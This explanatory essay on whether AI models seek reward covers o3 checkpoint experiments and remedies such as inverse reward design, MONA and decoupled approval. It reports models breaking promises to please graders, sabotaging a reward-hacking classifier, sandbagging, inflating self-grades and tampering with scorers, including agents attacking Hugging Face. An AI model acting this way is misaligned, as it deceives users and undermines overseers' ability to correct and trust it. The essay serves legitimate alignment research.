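The rise may occur because later checkpoints learn more from the documents. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. If a checkpoint slightly favoured the grader from the start, better learning could widen only the grader's gap. The researchers examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and judged that none adequately accounted for the rise. But all the checkpoints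 come from one training run of one model family.

A model could also follow the grader because it takes reward as evidence of what good code is. One of the synthetic documents describes graders that treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python, so a model trying to write good code could side with the grader against users. This explanation is harder to apply to the study's tests of honesty.

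### Honesty that depends on the grader

For these tests, the researchers wrote documents that set honesty against finishing the task. One copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completion at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

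| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from the documents that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Its rate before learning anything from the documents was already close to 87%, which suggests that it had been acting all along as though the grader rewarded completion.

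In one transcript, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasons that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest refusal, and then it breaks its promise without telling the user. The researchers acknowledge cherry-picking their transcripts, so the overall rates are better evidence. Those rates suggest that the grader's preference influenced the model more than the leadership's did.

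### Checking the method on known cases

Nobody has independent knowledge of o3's aims, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they knew something about. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to satisfy the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. For example, the version trained to satisfy the grader showed an 81-point gap in favor of the grader over users in its use of comprehensions.

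On three other sets of tasks, however, the version that pleases users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training did move it towards users. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model than at showing which authority it ranks first. An accidental difference between the documents about graders and those about users could bias the gap at every checkpoint, but it wouldn't explain a rise from one checkpoint to the next.

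Two models from Redwood Research provided a harder test. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. The grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals, was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating version seems to have learned something broader than editing tests.

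In Kimi K2.5, the other model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi became reward-seeking more slowly. A rise of that size calls for some caution, because measured rates can vary between runs of the same training set-up. When the researchers repeated one set-up five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points, even though the runs shared most of their documents.

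### What models write, and what they leave out

OpenAI had already seen a similar trend in o3's written reasoning. In March 2026, it described what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the story of its task, such as which hidden tests will run on its program or whether anyone monitors its tool use. This reasoning became more common over o3's capabilities training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In one test, it became more common even though the total reasoning stayed about the same length.

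Metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, or care about its grader without writing about it. This makes it hard to interpret what happened between the late checkpoint and the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Change in misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |
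| Quiz in which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

Under pressure to falsify records, the released o3 almost never did so, and it almost never mentioned graders. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether it had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI also confirmed metagaming in ordinary use, in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

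Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain evidence about reasoning that models don't write down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues summarise several from Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers altered the activations to counteract the model's representation of a grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it to earn reward. But a model could use such knowledge for many purposes, and the paper treats both results as evidence of grader awareness rather than as measurements of reward-seeking.

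The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". We'd expect this of a model that cares about approval, but also of one that wants a good score and fears that someone will cancel a suspicious one.

Cheating alone is weaker evidence of which reading a model acts on. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model tried to uncover a task's hidden tests, which would help whether its goal was passing tests, the grader's approval or a high score.

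### A model that weakened its own detector

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers used environments from the company's real training to build a model prone to reward hacking, and found that the reward hacking led to misbehaviour elsewhere. As mentioned earlier, this model wrote weak instructions for a classifier meant to detect reward hacking and other concerning reasoning. Its written reasoning was about how to weaken the classifier without making this obvious.

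Meinke considers this mild evidence that the model valued reward beyond its own episode, since the classifier wouldn't affect that episode's score. Meinke interprets the model as wanting future copies of itself to get reward easily.

Other explanations fit the same transcript. Learning to cheat might have made the model hostile to oversight in general, in which case it would sabotage a detector whether or not reward was at stake. This is harder to rule out because the classifier covered other concerning reasoning as well as reward hacking. The model might also have been imitating a misaligned AI from its training text. Researchers could test Meinke's interpretation by asking the same model to write two classifiers, one that threatens future rewards and one that detects some other kind of misconduct. If the model weakened only the first, his case would be much stronger.

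o3's capabilities training didn't have the same effect. OpenAI ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on o3 and found no misaligned answers or reasoning. Successful reward hacking had remained very rare during that part of o3's training, which may explain the difference. It also means that a model can become more sensitive to its grader without the broad misbehaviour that Anthropic saw.

Anthropic had built another model earlier in 2025, one with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. Its researchers used synthetic documents to teach the model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. This shows that a model can apply what it has read about graders to its own behavior. Because Anthropic trained for this result on purpose, we can't infer from it how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

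### Models that grade themselves

Researchers can also separate reward from the task by letting a model set its own reward. For *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ethan Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answers, and an external measure of quality determines the reward.
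- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself, but the external measure still determines the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself, and its own grade is the reward.

They first proved that the best policy in the Selfgrade condition always gives itself the top grade. Suppose the top grade earns 1 at every step and an honest grade earns at most r, which is less than 1. Giving the top grade forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can get. An honest grade now, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r. If r is 0.8, for example, each honest grade loses at least 0.2 that the model can't recover later.

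The trained models behaved much as the proof predicts. When Llama summarised news articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy in the Control condition was about 0.20. In the Selfgrade condition, its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average. In the Honest condition the excess was about 0.55, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The rest isn't necessarily overconfidence, because the accuracy measure compares a summary's wording with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score low. Inflation was smaller, about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative.

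The results don't show that Llama had a high grade as its goal. The training method reinforced the answer and the grade together, in proportion to how far the reward exceeded its recent average. If the average was 0.5 and the model gave a poor summary 0.9, both the summary and the grade were reinforced with a weight of 0.4. A habit of writing high numbers would therefore grow without any goal behind it, much as the CoinRun agents could learn to run right. Once nearly every grade was 0.95, the average was 0.95 too, so the reward had little effect on the summaries. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can have this habit and still do competent work.

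Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the grade inflation in these models. Africa and Ting warn that this separation might not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it, even if the grades had no effect on its reward.

### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

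Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents soon had a way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them and disqualify them. They put a great deal of effort into finding ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it.

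The episode separates several readings of the reward signal that usually coincide. The task was impossible, so an agent that wanted to do it as intended could gain nothing from studying the scorer, and an agent that only wanted to match the expected answer could already do so. The agents believed they still lacked the scorer's approval, and they wanted it even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment.

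It is less clear whose score the agents cared about. Some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the others, which looks like a desire for reward across all copies. But recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little budget left, and they told at least one agent that it had no score to lose because the scorer would disqualify it anyway. An agent that believed this gave up very little by volunteering. Wijk and colleagues attribute the cooperation to a general inclination to help peers and a belief that research into cheating would be widely useful. Neither motive requires an agent to value other agents' rewards for their own sake.

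### Turner's later argument

Since reward hacking has become common, people have asked Turner whether he still believes that reward is not the optimisation target. In a later essay he says he does, because "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. One is specification gaming, such as when a program prints stored answers. The other, which he calls reward optimisation, is when a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner argues that almost everything people had observed was specification gaming, which his original essay wasn't about.

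He cites an earlier Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards situations where it could edit its own reward function. By his count, Claude edited it in 8 of about 33,000 trials. He also argues that a model's written reasoning can't settle the question. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may just mean that it wants to do well, may be repeating what it has read about AIs, may want reward as a means to something else, or may value reward for its own sake.

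Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He says that to prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

The o3 study supplies some of the evidence Turner said was missing about models that choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering. The late checkpoint acted differently when its belief about the grader changed, so its talk of graders wasn't only a loose way of talking about good work. But the study doesn't meet his test, because a model that breaks its promise completes the task, and changing its quotation marks doesn't affect whether it does.

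A simpler test comes closer. A user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. In one run, a late o3 checkpoint answered 4, choosing the number that would be rewarded over the kind the user requested. Across the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. Those rates are well below 70%, and following a stated rule differs from interfering with the signal.

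Turner's distinction is hard to apply to the models that edited unit tests. As with the specified goal, whether editing the test file counts as tampering depends on where we say the reward process begins. So the claim that observed reward hacking is nearly all specification gaming depends partly on that choice.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into that claim, because what the agents tried counts as tampering with the scorer under almost any definition. But the attack doesn't show that they would choose reward over completing the task, since many of them couldn't complete it. Turner is right that reward hacking alone doesn't establish a model's goals. The newer evidence shows that some models' beliefs about a grader can override what their users or developers want, which is more than specification gaming requires. But it doesn't show that reward is those models' main goal.

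### Readings that still fit the evidence

In the synthetic documents, as in real training, the grader's approval, the stored score and the weight update normally go together. A model that adopts the grader's quotation marks could be optimizing for any of the three. Models' written reasoning doesn't help much in telling which. OpenAI found that the late o3 checkpoint used words such as "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so it may not have had separate concepts for them.

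The researchers could try to distinguish these readings by using different documents. Suppose the documents described a fault that stores a 0 whenever the grader approves of a program and a 1 whenever it doesn't. A model that optimized for approval would still write in the style the grader likes, but a model that optimized for a high stored score would avoid that style. Other documents could describe tests whose scores never reach the training system, which would affect only a model that optimized for the update. But the researchers found that models often failed to recall even simpler claims in complicated tasks, and they worry that more capable models might detect implanted beliefs. If a model's behaviour didn't change, they couldn't be sure whether the stored score had no influence on it or it had failed to learn about the fault.

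The contrastive method also does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for a further end, because both follow the grader whenever it matters. On the quiz in which a high score blocks deployment, the released o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose, and OpenAI thinks concern about deployment or restrictions on its capabilities was at least part of the reason. This hints at a further end, but a model that wanted only a good grade might do the same if it suspected that the real grader was looking for cunning.

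Researchers on the forum LessWrong have argued about how to interpret a checkpoint that chases reward so openly. One view is that a schemer would hide such behaviour, so the model probably just wants reward on the episode. The reply is that the model hadn't yet been through safety training, so it had never gained anything by hiding. Redwood's honest test, which offers a model control of its own reward, should in theory distinguish a schemer from a model that just wants reward. But this checkpoint speculated at length about what its testers really wanted after almost any mention of reward, and it could treat a truthful offer as another test to pass.

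## How should people specify objectives if reward can be read in several ways?

Developers have to train models before anyone can tell exactly which reading of reward those models will adopt. They can give a model evidence that distinguishes the intended reading from the alternatives, or design training so that a model with the wrong reading does little harm, and most proposals combine the two.

### Adding the missing cases

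The most direct remedy is to train on cases where the readings give different results. For the sorting task, the developers would correct the test that puts Émile last and add many lists with accented names. A model that orders letters by their codes would then earn 0 on those lists, and a model that orders the names correctly would earn 1. In the coin game, including a small share of levels where the readings give different results helped a great deal.

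This only works for differences that developers have thought of and can score correctly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual process "patching", in which someone notices bad behaviour and changes the reward to stop encouraging it. Patching fails if nobody can recognise the behaviour as bad. The paper's example of experts misjudging behaviour is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. The confusion did no harm because Go has a correct reward for winning. If the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy could be brilliant or could be exploiting an error in the reward, and people can't always tell which.

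Tampering is even harder to cover with training episodes. Suppose developers build a decoy, a writable file labelled as the model's score, and keep the real score elsewhere. A model that edits the decoy without passing the tests gets a 0 in the update, so it learns that editing such files isn't rewarded. A model that wants names in the right order would leave the file alone, but so would a model that wants a high number in the update and has learned to recognise decoys. The developers could let the model overwrite the real score and then use a different number in the update, but the model still wouldn't have touched the number they use. Each such episode ties the rival reading more closely to the number used in the update but doesn't rule it out.

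There may also be too many cases to supply. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that finds the best policy for a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They measure how much the written objective r̂ reveals about the designers' true preferences r\* by the mutual information I(r\*; r̂), which they count in bits. If the designers convey their preferences in a message of fixed length k, then

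k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

A choice between two given clips conveys at most one bit, so an objective that needed a billion bits would take at least a billion choices to specify. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would need impractically many bits.

Their result assumes that optimising an arbitrary objective is much worse than acting at random. In their comparison, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot rearranges the world to suit a meaningless objective. The danger comes from competence, and they also show that an agent with suitably limited abilities can do valuable work with an imperfect objective. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on ever longer lists of cases for extremely capable agents, but developers should still correct the tests they have.

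### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach is to build an agent that treats its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, an engineering counterpart of the evidential reading. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. The agent reasons backwards from the written reward, called the proxy, to the rewards the designer might have meant:

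P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w lists the true value of each feature of the world, w̃ is the proxy, and M̃ is the training environment. φ̃ is the average amount of each feature the agent would encounter if it followed the proxy in M̃. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

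Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target and expects only dirt and grass on the way. She gives it +10 for reaching the target, −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass. She hasn't thought about lava, so the code gives it 0. When deployed, the robot finds a short route across two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a long route across six squares of dirt. These proxy rewards add up to 10 − 2 + 0 = 8 for the short route and 10 − 6 = 4 for the long one, so a robot that takes them literally will drive into the lava.

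The training environment contained no lava, so when a robot uses inverse reward design, the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 whatever proxy the designer wrote. The value of lava therefore does not affect the exponential or Z(w). If the robot initially assigns equal probability to lava values of −10, 0 and +10, those probabilities stay equal after it updates on the proxy.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
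|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with lava | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| Long, all dirt | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the robot is uncertain between readings and maximises the average reward across them, it still takes the short route, as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the long route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the likely readings.

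The worst case depends on what the robot compares each plan with. If it scores both routes relative to the short one, the short route gets 0 under every reading, while the long route gets 6, −4 and −14. The long route's worst case is now lower, so the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing plans with typical behaviour in training. That behaviour never touches lava, so its score is the same under all three readings, and the robot takes the long route.

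They also gave a robot two sensors that agreed throughout training, as the box and the camera did. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot could not tell which sensor's reading the designer had meant to reward, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. This avoids the harm of choosing the wrong reading but doesn't determine which one is right.

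In these simulations, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that optimised the proxy. The method also worked when the designer had provided no lava detector and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the method then had to fit a weighted sum of the raw measurements to behaviour planned from those labels.

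The worst-case rule also makes a robot avoid good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. A bigger problem for the sorting task is that the method assumes the proxy works well in training. If the developers' tests already put Émile last, the agent would take that as good evidence of what they want. Inverse reward design protects against situations the designers didn't consider, but it doesn't correct systematic mistakes in the situations they did consider.

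Asking the designer is often better than assuming the worst. If the robot can find out what lava is worth, it gets 4 from the long route in the first case and 8 or 18 from the short route in the others, an average of 10. If it can't ask, its best average is 8, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 2.

In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The AI treats the person's instructions, choices and corrections as evidence about that function. Its objective is to maximize the shared function rather than a number in a log, and it has a reason to accept corrections that it believes are informative.

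The AI's belief about how a person's actions relate to the true reward has to come from its designers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that the AI never observes the true reward, so it can't learn this relation from experience. If the designers specify it wrongly, the AI may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. The AI may also have a strong enough incentive to gather information that it interrogates people by force. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because the AI's inferences depend on its assumptions about human mistakes.

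### Protecting the grader and its inputs

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, as when a model edits the grader's code, from tampering with its inputs, as when a model feeds the grader a false test report. They accept that this distinction requires designers to say which part of the world is the reward function and how it should operate. Carlsmith's specified goal requires the same boundary.

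To prevent tampering with the function, they suggest planning by the current reward function. A standard agent adds up future rewards as the future function will compute them, while the proposed agent at time k uses the function it has now:

standard: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
current-function planning: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Suppose the current grader gives 1 for a sorted list and 0 for an unsorted one, and an agent could replace it with a grader that gives 100 for any output. A standard agent scores each outcome with the grader in force at the time, so it expects 100 from the replacement. An agent that scores future outcomes with the current grader expects 0 if the list would then be left unsorted.

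Another choice affects whether the agent will accept corrections. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this by working out what an ideal agent would do under each option in a grid. The agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes it in other ways.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
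| Standard | Changes the function to reward both, and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Plans by the current function and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Plans by the current function and ignores later changes to it | Doesn't avoid the user or alter the function, and gathers diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended function | Visits the user early, then gathers diamonds |

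An agent that foresees the correction to its reward function resists it, because its future self would stop gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its goal will never change has no reason to resist the correction, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental changes.

Neither kind of current-function planning prevents tampering with inputs. If an agent tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera, the unchanged function still gives a high reward. Everitt and colleagues consider scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The agent would still believe that the diamonds are only pictures, so taping them up would earn it no extra reward. But the reward function must match the way the agent encodes its beliefs. If one version of the agent writes 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained version writes it as (0.1, 0.9),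 the same reward function would encourage opposite behaviour.

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues developed at DeepMind in 2020, instead breaks the connection between tampering and what training reinforces. The agent takes one action, a, but asks an overseer about another, q, which it draws independently from the same policy. The update then strengthens or weakens q. If tampering adds an amount c(a) to whatever approval the system records, its average effect on the update is

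E[c(a) ∇ log π(q)] = E[c(a)] · E[∇ log π(q)] = 0

The second factor is 0 because probabilities must sum to 1, so the pushes on different actions cancel.

Suppose the overseer gives honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to the recorded approval. If the agent asks about the action it took, tampering gets 10 and work gets 1. Suppose instead that it asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and that it tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 5 on average whichever action the agent asks about, so work gets 6 and tampering gets 5, and training favours work. Uesato and colleagues also tested this method in simulated 3D environments where agents could tamper with their feedback. The guarantee fails if the effect of tampering can depend on which action the agent asks about, for example if it makes the overseer approve of tampering in particular. The overseer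 must also be able to judge an action without waiting for its results.

These designs make a desire for the grader's output less dangerous, but they don't correct the grader. An agent that plans by the current function still puts Émile last if that function rewards doing so. Everitt and colleagues also leave out the possibility that a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its training optimises. Their agents plan explicitly with a reward function, which most language models don't do.

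### Shortening the span

Some ways of cheating take several steps. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that has to pass them. Valid, correct tests earn reward even if they cover very little. The model can therefore write tests that all have the same answer and submit a program that always gives it.

Ordinary training credits the tests with the reward that the program earns later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be:

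reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

Suppose a model writes tests and then a program. Any valid tests get a reward of 1, and the program gets 1 if the tests are trivial or 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it credits trivial tests with 2 and thorough ones with 1.6. MONA doesn't count the program's reward towards the tests. If the overseer can't tell the two sets of tests apart, they score the same, so the model has no incentive to write trivial ones. If the overseer adds 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, the thorough tests score 1.8 and the trivial ones 1.2.

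Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash models ten times with each method. Ordinary training produced programs that earned a high measured reward but scored low on good tests that the researchers had held back. MONA's programs earned a lower measured reward but did much better on those tests. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Ordinary training taught it to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary, in a form that a monitor missed. MONA did not teach it to do this. In a small grid world, ordinary training taught agents to block a camera so they could score twice, and MONA prevented this too.

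MONA makes some differences between readings less dangerous because it removes the training incentive to set up a later reward. A model that optimizes for a high return on its current action can't gain from a tampering plan that raises reward ten steps later, but it can still gain from flattering the overseer now. Multi-step cheating also comes back if approval depends on results, because an overseer who waits to see whether the program passes its tests will end up approving trivial tests.

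The drawback is that MONA won't teach strategies that look bad to the overseer but turn out to be excellent, like AlphaGo's 37th move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think the risks are too limited to justify the lost performance. Redwood Research suggests a way to recover some of that performance. Once a model aims only to maximize the return on its current action, developers could set the approval term to zero in deployment. Each action's return would then equal the final reward, so the model would choose all its actions to increase that reward. This depends on training producing such a model, and MONA might instead produce one with a mixture of other motives.

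### Telling the model what the rewarded behaviour means

In inoculation prompting, described earlier, developers leave the reward alone and tell the model during training that it may exploit the tests.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025 by training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added an instruction to always speak Spanish during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, the model didn't adopt it as a general habit. The same year, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that pass only the supplied tests. If the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less without the request than if they hadn't. Instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training were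 also better at keeping the model from learning it.

In a November 2025 reinforcement learning study, Anthropic changed one line in a model's standing instructions to say that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour on other tasks fell by 75–90%. So the same rewarded actions can teach a model different things, depending on whether developers have told it those actions are acceptable.

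The permission removes a disadvantage of wanting to help, but it doesn't penalise the rival goals. A model that wants high scores also exploits the tests when it has permission, and earns the same reward of 1. So which goal the model learns depends on which is easiest to learn in training. The method also doesn't distinguish the goal of passing tests from the goal of getting a high stored score. Redwood Research recommends checking the trained model with a prompt that doesn't permit cheating, because any cheating that remains is evidence of misalignment.

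### Cohen's remedies for more capable agents

Cohen and colleagues consider five ways to stop an advanced agent from intervening in its own reward: myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. Each could undermine an assumption in the argument about the box and the camera.

A myopic agent cares only about its next few rewards, so an experiment uses up too much of the time it cares about. On the Hear This Idea podcast, Cohen found it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its next hour of reward, but he was nervous about lengthening the span. One of his worries is that a clock has to signal the end of the hour. If the agent can block that signal, the safe span depends on how long it would take to break the clock, which may be much less time than seizing power would take.

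Cohen has proposed combining myopia with a sealed room. An operator sits inside with a terminal, asks the AI questions and rewards its answers. The AI can only display text, and it optimizes only for rewards given before the door opens. If sensors detect a possible leak, the episode ends. The AI can still learn from earlier episodes, even though it optimizes only for reward in the current one. It might manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, but it wouldn't gain from getting the operator to do something outside afterwards. The drawback is that the AI can help the world only through what the operator understands and takes out of the room.

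Imitation learning avoids the problem by training a model to act as a person would, rather than to choose actions for their expected reward. It is safest when the person has no reason to tamper and the model copies well, including in situations the examples don't cover. But it gives up much of what people want from very capable AI. As Marklund and colleagues note, rewarding outcomes lets designers ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

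Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as a compromise between imitation and maximisation. The agent considers the plans a person might make, ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. If one human plan in a million involves tampering, the agent tampers at most once in 10,000, even if every tampering plan is in the top 1%. This protection weakens when the agent repeats the procedure. Over three successive decisions, the risk could rise by a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, so the agent would no longer be guaranteed to avoid tampering even most of the time.

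A risk-averse agent could protect itself against confusing the box with the camera. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 under both the distal and the proximal model, while covering the camera earns 0.4 under the distal model and 1 under the proximal one. An agent that maximises its worst case does the ordinary work, but only as long as it still considers the distal model. In the earlier calculation, one false number in front of the camera reduced the odds on that model from 9 to 1/11, and a second would reduce them to 1/1,089. An agent that ignores models less than 1% likely would then start to tamper. Such agents are also hard to build, and on the podcast Cohen described his difficulty getting a practical version to run efficiently.

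Inverse reinforcement learning removes the reward channel and has the agent infer what people want from their behaviour. The agent still has to observe that behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues note that the usual assumption, that people act roughly rationally, doesn't hold for data the agent has tampered with. It is also difficult to tell people's goals from their mistakes.

Cohen also rejects the common suggestion of having somewhat superhuman AIs guard a more capable one. If the guards also want secure rewards, the more capable AI can offer them maximal reward forever in return for staying quiet, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. His objection assumes the guards care about rewards far into the future. A guard that cares only about its current episode might report the offer, at least if it expects a reward for doing so.

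### Training against the warning signs

In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen warns that training a model until it passes tests for reward-seeking could replace a visible problem with a hidden one. A reward-seeker is relatively easy to notice, because it may accept an honest offer of control over its reward or try to seize the signal. Penalising this behaviour could teach the model to aim at the intended task, but it could also teach it to treat every such offer as a trick, or favour a model that gives up the reward because it aims to stay in use.

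As a simplified example, suppose developers have 100 candidate models, of which 20 pursue the intended task, 60 seek reward and 20 seek influence in deployment. An honest test catches 90% of the reward-seekers, 5% of the influence-seekers and none of the models that pursue the intended task.

| Goal | Before the test | After rejecting those caught |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | 20 | 20 |
| Reward | 60 | 6 |
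| Influence in deployment | 20 | 19 |

The test helps, raising the share of models with the intended goal from 20% to 44%. But 19 of the 25 remaining bad models are influence-seekers, compared with 20 of 80 before, and repeating the test would remove few of them. Training models against the test is riskier than using it to reject them, because training can also turn a reward-seeker into a model that passes.

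Mallen warns about what could happen but doesn't estimate how often it would. His warning is hard to check. For example, OpenAI couldn't tell whether safety training had made the released version of o3 honest or had taught it not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some good tests out of training and using them only for measurement. Mallen doesn't think that is enough, because other changes to training could still make a model better at avoiding notice. He also expects commercial pressure to matter, since a developer whose models keep failing can deploy one anyway, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind its competitors. When a model fails a held-back test, it is better to look for the cause, such as faulty tests that reward cheating, and fix it before training again.

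### What a designer should write down

A designer can start with the intended reading, in terms that don't mention reward. For the sorting task, it might be:

*Return the names in the order that is standard in the user's language. If the language is unclear and affects the order, ask. Do not change the tests, the grader or the stored scores, even if a change would raise the score.*

This settles the disagreement between French and Swedish users, and defines both where the reward process begins and what counts as a fault for whoever repairs the tests. The designer should then list the rival readings, a case where they would lead to different behaviour, and a test for that case.

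| Rival reading | Case where it departs | Test and intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Order letters by their codes | Names with É or Å | Compare with lists that speakers of each language have sorted; the orders match |
| Pass the tests | A visible test contradicts the request | Include a faulty test; the model follows the request and reports the fault |
| Please the grader | The grader and the user want different things | Give copies opposite beliefs about the grader; both follow the user |
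| Get a high stored score | The score is writable | Leave it writable in an isolated copy of the system; the model doesn't edit it |
| Stay in use | An honest report could lead to withdrawal | Have the model review a copy's misconduct; it reports what it finds |

Developers can safely train on many cases of the first two kinds, as long as they hold some back. They know the right answer in these cases whatever the model's motives, and the cases teach the intended behaviour directly. They should be much more reluctant to train on the last three, because those tests stop being useful once the model learns to recognise them.

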